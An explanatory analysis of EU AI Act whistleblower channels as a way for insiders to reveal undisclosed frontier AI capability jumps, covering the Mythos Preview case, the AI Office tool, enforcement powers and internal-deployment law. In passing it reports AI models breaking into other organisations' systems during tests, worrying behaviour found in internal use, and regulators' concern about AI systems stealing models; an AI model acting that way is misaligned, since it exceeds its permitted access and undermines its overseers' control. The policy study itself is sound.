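# EU AI Act whistleblower channels as a source of information about frontier AI capabilities

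## What insiders know before a model is released

The EU AI Act whistleblower channels let people who work for AI developers report suspected breaches of the Act. The main channel is an online inbox at the European Commission that accepts anonymous reports. It opened on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, a separate law, the Whistleblower Directive, has covered people who make such reports and forbidden their employers to punish them for it.

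The channels exist to help the Commission enforce the Act, but they might also be a source of information about frontier AI capabilities. AI companies work with their strongest models for weeks or months before the public learns what those models can do. An employee who has seen such a model work may know things that governments don't. Whether that information could reach the Commission through the channels depends first on who inside a company knows what, and when, and then on the law, the willingness of staff to report, and the time available.

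### From training to release

A language model starts as a training run. The developer trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it further to make it a useful and well-behaved assistant, and saves copies along the way. These copies, or snapshots, let staff test the model long before they have finished it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company announced on 7 April 2026, sets out with dates what happened next in one case. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

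The staff who ran the training could be the first to notice what the model was capable of. Early signs of very strong general capabilities worried the company enough that it added a step to its procedure. Employees could use snapshots of earlier models as soon as they had passed the tests that run alongside training. This time the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and let only a small group work with it. Specialists in alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and security ran roughly a dozen sets of tests in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They condensed the results into one recommendation, research leadership reviewed it, and on 24 February 2026 the company opened the model to widespread internal use.

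That last step is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, before release or without one. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it can be temporary or last for a model's whole life, and that the work can be in human resources or legal affairs as well as in research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus mainly on research: engineering the next model, generating its training data and evaluating it. An engineer who gives a model that sort of work every day learns things about it that test scores would not show.

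Anthropic also learned things from daily use that its test team had missed. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all with early versions of the model, and it found the most worrying behaviour only through monitored use, after the 24-hour review had ended. Anthropic acknowledges that when it first deployed those early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. Insiders do know first, but they don't all learn at the same time. A small group has test results on the first day, a much larger group has experience using the model some weeks later, and the two groups may know different things.

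A few people outside the company get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and to a small number of partners. Release is the final stage, and it is optional. Anthropic decided against making Mythos Preview generally available and offered it only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

The time a model spends inside a company before release varies. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put it at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. For GPT-5 they can cite only three weeks of outside testing before release, and they caution that the exact length is often unknown. They think the gap between internal and public models could widen again, because a company with a model that speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors.

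Outsiders know little about a model before its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Kwon and Casper, contrasts AI with medicine, where a drug company must submit its trial protocols to the American regulator before testing starts. They argue that internal deployment gives no comparable signal, and that governments and the public generally lack basic information about it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose some of the missing information: roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are, how long the model works without human steering, and how far its abilities differ from those of the company's public models.

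### How the public learnt of Mythos

The public first heard of the Mythos model on 26 March 2026, thirty days after widespread internal use had begun, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes a cache of close to 3,000 unpublished files. According to the draft, the company had finished training the model, which scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and was well ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store and confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". Another file described a planned retreat in the English countryside where the heads of European companies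 would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

This was a mild case of secrecy. Some customers were already testing the model, and the company was evidently preparing to announce it. Twelve days after the leak, it published a system card of more than 240 pages. By June, Anthropic (2026) had issued another card for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Still, for a month the public had no way of knowing about an advance that its own developer thought exceptional, and they found out because a publishing system was badly configured, not because of a legal duty or an employee's report.

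### Three kinds of capability jump

A capability jump here means a large advance in what a laboratory's best model can do, beyond what the public or regulators know about. The law does not use the term. An advance can count even if regulators know about it, as long as the public does not, which may have been the case with Mythos Preview once government testers had it. The term also covers three rather different events, and the differences matter to anyone who might report one.

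The most familiar event is a stronger new model. Mythos Preview is a clear case, since Anthropic describes it as a larger jump than most earlier releases. In a test of how much a model can speed up language-model training code, Opus 4.6 averaged a 34-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview about 52-fold. A new model is the hardest of the three events to hide from a company's own staff, because it has a name, a training run and, once internal deployment begins, many users.

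A jump in capability can also come from better tools or methods around an old model. Engineers usually run a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The Mythos card describes a test of speeding up low-level chip code in which Opus 4.6 reached a best result of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Mythos Preview, the new model, reached 399 times. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with 8 hours of work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so the change of scaffold alone moved the older model from just below the 8-hour mark to well past the 40-hour mark. These are best results on a single task, and gains elsewhere may not be as large. Because no new model appeared, an outsider counting models would have noticed nothing, and inside the company perhaps only the team that built the scaffold would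 have known at first.

The remaining kind is a measured speed-up of the laboratory's own research. Anthropic watches for it because of a possible feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, the process at the centre of the 2025 forecast scenario *AI 2027*. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI could either replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate progress, for instance by doubling its pace. To look for acceleration, the company combines hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index, fits one straight line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to those of its recent ones, and compares the slopes:

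acceleration ratio = recent slope ÷ earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. The measure is more useful for ruling out acceleration than for proving its cause, because AI, extra staff or more computing power could each raise the ratio.

Mythos Preview's gains did lie above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI-driven research. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model. Part of the evidence was a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Charnock and colleagues note that the company also reported that staff were, on average, four times as productive with the model's help. These findings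 are compatible because Anthropic expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than a doubling of individual productivity. But an employee who knew only the fourfold figure could honestly report a dramatic increase in research speed that the company's measurements did not support. Judging this well requires seeing the index, the staffing and the computing budget together, and probably few people in any laboratory can.

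### The Act, the AI Office and the Directive

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists duties for all such providers, including technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm tied to the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google,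 OpenAI and others have signed. Delaney and colleagues point out that signatories must tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the Act itself covers internal deployment.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers' duties began to apply in 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now investigate breaches, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI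 Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Those incidents had already made headlines. A regulator can hardly ask about an incident it has never heard of, but an insider could report it.

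The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of listed EU laws. Employers may not dismiss, demote or otherwise retaliate against them, and an employer who takes action against someone after a report must show that the report was not the reason. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for a website on the AI Act that the Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. People who report keep this protection even if they turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and that it showed a breach.

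The main dates are these:

- 24 November 2025: the AI Office's inbox for whistleblowers opens.
- 2 August 2026: the Directive begins to cover reports of AI Act breaches, and the Commission gains its powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

The inbox was open for just over eight months before the Directive covered reports under the Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) noted at the launch that legal protection would start only in August. Some AI concerns could already qualify for protection under older headings such as product safety or data protection.

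### An argument in five premises

Taken together, these facts suggest that an employee could use the EU's channels to reveal a capability jump that a laboratory has made and not disclosed. For that to work, five things must be true:

1. Insiders know of the jump before the public and regulators do.
2. The jump is something that the law lets them report.
3. The law protects them if they report it.
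4. Some of them will in fact report it.
5. The information reaches people who can act on it in time.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, which can be unlikely even if each one is fairly likely. For example, if each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real probabilities.

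The Mythos case supports the first premise well for a new model. It gives less support for a gain from better scaffolding, because fewer people would know, and even less for a research speed-up, because most people who noticed something would have only part of the evidence. The number of people who know also affects the fourth premise, since one employee in several hundred may be enough to produce a report, but a team of five may well include nobody willing to make one.

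The second premise looks like the main difficulty. The Directive protects reports of breaches, and a company does not break a rule merely by building a surprisingly capable model. An employee would need to connect the jump in capability to a duty the company had failed to meet, such as assessing systemic risk. The third premise depends partly on the second, since only qualifying reports are protected.

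National authorities may not respond to a whistleblower's report until after the developer has published information about the model's capabilities. The Directive gives authorities three months to respond, or six in some cases. Mythos Preview went from its first widespread internal use to a published system card in six weeks.

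## How the AI Office's whistleblower tool works

The whistleblower tool is a web form with an inbox. The European Commission offers it to people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. They fill in the form, a few officials read it, and the office decides whether to take the matter up with the company.

### Who can report

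In questions and answers published at the launch and quoted by Creatives Unite, the Commission listed current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies as people who can use the tool. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds contractors and suppliers. AIWI interprets the tool as open to anyone who obtained the information through their work. That would probably include some outsiders who see a model before its public release, such as staff at a firm that a laboratory pays to test it. AIWI puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers and advised the AI Office while it was drafting the tool's policies, so it is well informed about the tool but not a neutral judge of it.

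People outside the EU can also report, which matters because many of the leading laboratories are American. *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, explains that the AI Office's remit covers all AI products available in the EU, so an engineer in California can report her employer to the office. The office promises to keep reports confidential, but the Directive would not protect her against retaliation.

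### What people can report

At the launch, the Commission asked for information about internal practices that might violate the AI Act. AIWI quotes the Commission as also welcoming reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". This wording was broad enough to cover capability jumps. An engineer who thought that an undisclosed model could help someone make a biological weapon could have reported it without working out which article of the Act the company had broken.

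The invitation has since narrowed. The Commission's page for the tool, last updated on 31 July 2026, refers to "harmful practices or other violations" of the Act and omits the phrase about other activities. The word "other" suggests that a harmful practice must also be a violation. But Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, lists harmful practices and suspected infringements as alternatives.

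The change may make little difference to how officials treat reports. AIWI expected the office to assess a concern and send feedback even if it turned out not to be a violation, and officials seem unlikely to discard a serious warning because it doesn't cite an article of the Act. The change could have a larger effect on people who have not yet reported anything. Someone who has seen a surprising test result and reads the current page to find out whether the Commission wants to hear about it could reasonably conclude that it doesn't.

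### From the form to an answer

The form accepts reports in any official EU language and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), in any relevant format. A report on a capability jump might therefore include benchmark results, a chart comparing the new model with the public one, or a message from management about who may know of the jump. The software seems to come from a private supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the name of EQS Group, a German software company, appears at the foot of the Commission's separate complaint tool, and Latvijas Banka lists both tools at the same web domain.

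Whistleblowers can report anonymously or give their name and rely on the AI Office to keep it confidential. In both cases, officials post questions and case updates in the inbox, and the whistleblower returns there to read and reply. If an anonymous whistleblower never returns, the office has no other way to contact them.

Follow-up questions are probably more valuable for capability jumps than for most other subjects. Officials would struggle to assess a bare claim that a laboratory has a far stronger model than is publicly known. They would want to know which tests the model took, with what scaffold, and how the company's previous best model did on the same tests. Claims about research speed need even more checking, as Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure showed. An official could use the inbox to ask whether the whistleblower had seen the company's measurements of its overall progress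 or only a survey of staff.

According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The office also has written internal procedures for protecting identities. AIWI rates the arrangement above the Commission's tip lines for its digital-market laws because the AI Office volunteered to meet the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities, which no EU-level body had done before. However, AIWI says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

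Encryption and a consent rule give little protection when the information itself can identify the whistleblower. If five people have seen a result and the company learns that the Commission knows about it, the company has five people to suspect. The risk of identification is lowest for a new model in widespread internal use, and highest for a better scaffold or a measured research speed-up.

The AI Office has committed itself to a timetable, which Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out as follows:

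- within 7 working days, the office confirms that it has received the report;
- within 14 working days, it tells the reporter whether it is competent to handle the case;
- within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it gives feedback on what it has done.

AIWI gives the first limit as seven days rather than seven working days, and does not mention the second. Pingen's account is more detailed and probably the better guide. The difference is small, since seven working days come to between nine and eleven calendar days, leaving aside public holidays. Fourteen working days come to between eighteen and twenty. The last deadline matters most. It is a deadline for feedback, and the office does not promise in either account to finish an investigation by then.

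The AI Office decides whether a report falls within its remit and refers those that don't to channels run by member states, whose national authorities supervise most AI systems. A report about a general-purpose model should normally stay with the AI Office. Before reporting anything, people can ask the office how the process works and whether the tool is the right place for their concern. There seems to be some demand for this advice. One employee of a frontier company told AIWI in a 2025 survey that a dedicated channel would be extremely valuable if staff could be certain that using it was "authorized and appropriate".

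### The two complaint channels

The AI Office's complaint tool is one of two other channels that are easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool. It is based on Article 85 of the Act and is open to any person or organisation, with or without a connection to the company. It covers only AI systems under the office's exclusive supervision, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under the European Commission's instructions, complaints cannot concern Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models, and complainants must identify themselves.

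The remaining channel covers Articles 53 to 55, but it is only for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. In its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint, and email a signed form. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the company under complaint can access the file to defend itself. This could deter a small firm from filing a complaint against a supplier it depends on.

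| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover duties on general-purpose models? | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Yes | Yes, if the reporter wishes |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies building on another company's model | Yes | No |

The whistleblower tool is the only one of these channels likely to help reveal a hidden capability jump. A journalist or academic who suspected that a laboratory was concealing a much stronger model could not use the complaint tool, because it does not cover the duties on models. A downstream provider could report a breach of those duties, but it would rarely know about a model that the laboratory had kept internal.

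### What the AI Office can do with a tip

A tip gives the AI Office a reason to use its own powers, but it doesn't oblige a company to do anything. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, its regular talks with companies about how they assess and reduce systemic risk, its "first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases where these informal talks are not enough. A tip about an undisclosed model might therefore lead first to a question in one of these talks, and the public probably wouldn't hear about it.

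The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance with the duties on general-purpose models. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that ignores a request also risks a fine.

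An insider's report could make such a request much more effective. Officials who know nothing about a model can only ask general questions, which a company can answer in general terms without lying. If they have heard about a particular evaluation, they can ask for its results and will notice if the reply omits them. But a specific request can also expose the reporter. If the Commission asks for a document that the company has never mentioned to anybody, the company will know that somebody has talked. Officials could hide the question among broader ones or send similar questions to several companies, but this would make the inquiry slower and less precise.

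If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, confirms that the office may obtain access to a model to evaluate it. An evaluation would be difficult, but it would be the most direct way to check a claim about capability, because the office would no longer depend on the company's own results. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the office can get outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing.

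Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also fine the company, but an order might hurt the largest laboratories more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement, as happened under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. An order to withdraw a model is less of a threat to a company that has not released it and has no plans to.

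For AI systems under its exclusive supervision, the office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. Mondaq describes no equivalent powers for general-purpose models, where the office has to work from documents, the company's answers and its own evaluations. An employee who volunteers information can partly make up for the missing interviews. The legal uncertainty over internal deployment affects all of this, since the Commission can enforce only the duties that the Act imposes.

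### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. It more likely sent the first requests on 24 August than on 29 August, the other reported date. The earlier date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may be that of the announcement, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that over that weekend Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, posted on LinkedIn about enforcing the Act.

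One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and the summaries of training data that providers must publish. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but the Commission's spokesman gave that figure for both sets together. Virkkunen later said, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about twenty received the copyright ones, which fits the spokesman's account. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Virkkunen then confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

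Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises what she told the news site Euractiv about the safety questions. The Commission asked how laboratories protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

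These questions are mostly about safeguards. As reported, none of them covers how far a laboratory's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. The answers about outside evaluators might incidentally reveal something about that gap, but a company could describe its security and monitoring fully and truthfully without disclosing a jump in capability.

No account of the requests mentions a tip, and they can be explained without one. Boursorama connects them with the summer's widely reported incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which anyone outside the companies could see. A tip could still have prompted some of the questions. If the office kept its promise of confidentiality, it would be unlikely to announce that an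 employee had prompted them, and a question that came from an insider would not stand out among a dozen or so going to several companies at once.

Virkkunen's remarks suggest that insiders could help most by giving regulators a way to check companies' claims about what their AI can do. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says that industry warnings that AI might one day wipe out humanity could be part of the companies' marketing. Regulators have good reason to be wary of such public claims. Internal test results from an employee would be harder to dismiss as advertising, and they might equally show that a company had exaggerated.

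### How much people use the tool

The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. Its page for the tool gives no count of reports, and neither does its August 2026 notice on the start of enforcement, which describes all three channels. Nobody outside the Commission can therefore tell how many reports, if any, AI developers' staff have sent, or whether any concerned an undisclosed model. Publishing an annual total with a rough breakdown by subject would be unlikely to put any whistleblower at risk unless the numbers were very small.

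## Whether a hidden capability jump breaches the AI Act

The AI Act does not require companies to announce new capabilities, although some forecasters of near-term AGI want such a duty. A laboratory can lawfully keep a breakthrough quiet as long as it assesses the risks and gives the AI Office what the law requires. The second premise of the argument, that the law lets an employee report the jump, can therefore be true only if the company has failed in some other duty.

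The clearest breaches are failing to notify the Commission of a large training run and misleading the AI Office. The law is much less clear about models kept inside the company, where a hidden jump is most likely. People who report unclear cases can still be protected, because the Directive also covers those who are reasonably mistaken about a breach.

### The duty to notify the Commission

A provider's earliest duty, to notify the European Commission, can arise before a model exists. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this duty works. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed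 to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes this threshold, or after the provider learns that it will.

Companies allocate computing power before they train a model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate passes the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. If Anthropic followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, officials knew well before the leak of March 2026 that a large model was coming.

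Regulators would not have learned from a notification how capable the model was, because a notification does not have to include test results. It has to give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the company arrived at it. A training run ten times the size of the company's last one would suggest a stronger model, but the European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

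At this stage, the Commission expects evidence about capabilities only from a provider that claims its model is too weak to pose systemic risk. That provider should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. If the Commission accepts the claim and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again. Hiding a capability jump in such a model would be a clear breach, but a frontier laboratory is unlikely to make that claim about its best model.

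The notification duty also does not cover jumps that take little computing power. A developer that found a much more efficient way to train could reach frontier capabilities with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, because the classification depends on capabilities. But it would not have to notify anybody, since only compute triggers the notification until the Commission adds other criteria.

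Further training of an existing model can also escape the notification requirement. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider that has already notified the Commission of a model has no new model to report. But a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute generally becomes the provider of a new model and must notify the Commission. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, an outside company that used another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it would have to notify the Commission, while the original developer could use the same amount without doing so. The Commission's reason for the outsider rule is that so much extra training should change a model significantly, which is presumably just as true when the original developer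 does it.

### Documentation, risk and truthful answers

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation on each model they place on the market and to update it throughout the model's lifecycle. The documentation must cover how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. A company that ran new tests, got startling results and left them out would breach this article. But a company keeps the documentation in its own files until the AI Office asks for it, so it could record a capability jump accurately without anyone outside reading about it.

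Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk and is the best fit for most jumps. It requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to assess risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Giving hundreds of employees access to a much stronger model looks like a key decision, although the guidelines do not list it as an example. An employee who knew that the company had skipped this assessment could report it, and the report would also reveal the jump.

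The type of capability matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. A large improvement in finding software vulnerabilities would easily raise such a risk, unlike a large improvement in translating poetry.

Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as their example of a breach that an employee could report. This example may be useful for reporting capability jumps, because the Act requires an "adequate" level of protection and a stronger model is more attractive to thieves. Safeguards that were adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for one that can find unknown flaws in major operating systems. An employee could report the inadequate safeguards without settling whether the new capability was itself reportable.

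The duty to report serious incidents is less useful, since a capability jump is not an incident. But an incident can reveal a jump, for instance when a model breaks into a system that its developer thought it couldn't. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Code of Practice gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

According to Mondaq, Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests, and for obstructing an evaluation. A misleading answer about a capability jump is covered whatever the size of the jump.

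According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Since the Commission counts later development as part of the same model, a company might claim the later deadline for a heavily upgraded version of an old model. That would defeat much of the purpose of the duties, and the Commission would probably resist it, but an employee who reports such a model before August 2027 should expect the company to make this argument.

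### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties are general, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report when they place a model with systemic risk on the market. Pistillo notes that Measure 7.1 requires the report to cover the versions of the model the company sells or uses, and the company's own uses of it. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. A company that reported honestly would therefore give officials some idea of coming developments.

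The Code also requires signatories to assess whether a model could automate AI research, which it lists as a source of systemic risk. This capability is behind the third kind of jump, a speed-up of the laboratory's own research, which the Act's articles do not mention. The Code does not require signatories to announce how much faster their research has become.

A Model Report can go out of date within weeks. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools or more computing power at the time of use. The duty applies when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has "materially undermined" its earlier justification for considering the model safe.

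The weakness is that the company decides what is material. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can change greatly through small steps, none of which seems to need an update. For example, ten successive improvements of 7% almost double a model's performance (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). A regulator who sees only the Model Report cannot add up the steps, but an employee who has used the model throughout can notice how much it has improved. The company would find it hard to defend ten judgements of "immaterial" if they were viewed together.

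Signatories also choose their own limits. Under Measure 4.1, they define risk tiers and decide what level is acceptable, and under Measure 4.2, they may continue to develop or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Written limits can provide very clear evidence. If a company wrote that it would stop at a certain capability but carried on after reaching it, anyone who had read the policy and seen the test result could report the contradiction.

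A provider can break the Code without breaching the Act. The European Commission describes the Code's measures as ones that providers "may implement" to comply with Articles 53 and 55, so a company can decline to sign and comply in another way. But a signatory relies on the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. If it departs from a measure and has no other way to show that it assessed and reduced the risk, it has probably breached Article 55. A missing update to a Model Report is best treated as evidence of a breach. It helps if an employee names the article as well as the measure, and says what the company failed to assess.

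### Whether the Act covers models that stay inside

All these duties apply only if the Act covers the model. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally.

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is the model together with the interface, tools and permissions that let people use it. Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article covers only placing them on the market. On a plain reading, then, a company that builds a model and keeps it has not triggered the duties on models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach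 the market. So does recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which the duties start once a model is on the market.

Pistillo answers with an argument from the same recital. A model needs access to code, computers and other tools to be of much use inside a company, so the company has to build it into a system. The company puts that system into service when it gives it to its staff. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market, so the duties on models apply. Kwon and Casper agree that this would cover most models doing operational work inside a company.

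Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that supplying a model for use in the company's own business counts as placing it on the market. He has less confidence in this argument because it would mostly erase a distinction the Act draws between two terms. He adds that it would be inconsistent for the Act to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, because a company would then have duties for its weaker, specialised internal tools but none for its most powerful ones.

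The biggest obstacle to his argument is another sentence of recital 97, which he quotes in a footnote. Under that sentence, the duties on models "in any case" do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to what it supplies to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption applies even if the company has built the model into a system. Neither sentence settles the matter, since a recital can help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. But a company that relies on the exemption could hardly dismiss the other sentence for being only part of a recital.

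The Commission has taken a position between the two. Its guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service the company offers to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The dispute is therefore largely about what "essential" means.

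A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build its next product could call the model a convenience, because its engineers built earlier products without it and could do so again, only more slowly. On this view, an essential model would be one that the service could not run without, such as a filter that checks every customer's request. The opposing view is based on how much work these models now do. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's aim of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The narrow meaning of "essential" is closer to ordinary usage, but it becomes harder to defend as a company hands over more of the work, because few people would call a model inessential if it did most of the research behind a product.

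The answer therefore depends on facts that outsiders lack, such as how much of the work the model does and whether the company could meet its release dates without it. An employee's report could help the AI Office establish that the Act applies.

#### The research exclusions

Companies might also rely on two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented if it serves to develop a product or scale up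 its production. He derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehaviour, would pass both. A model that improves the company's training methods would fail the purpose test.

The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A laboratory would probably prefer the data protection definition, but it would still have trouble satisfying the words "specifically" and "sole". A general-purpose model that writes product code and also runs scientific experiments does not have science as its sole purpose, however broadly one defines science. Pistillo therefore seems right that the exclusion is narrow.

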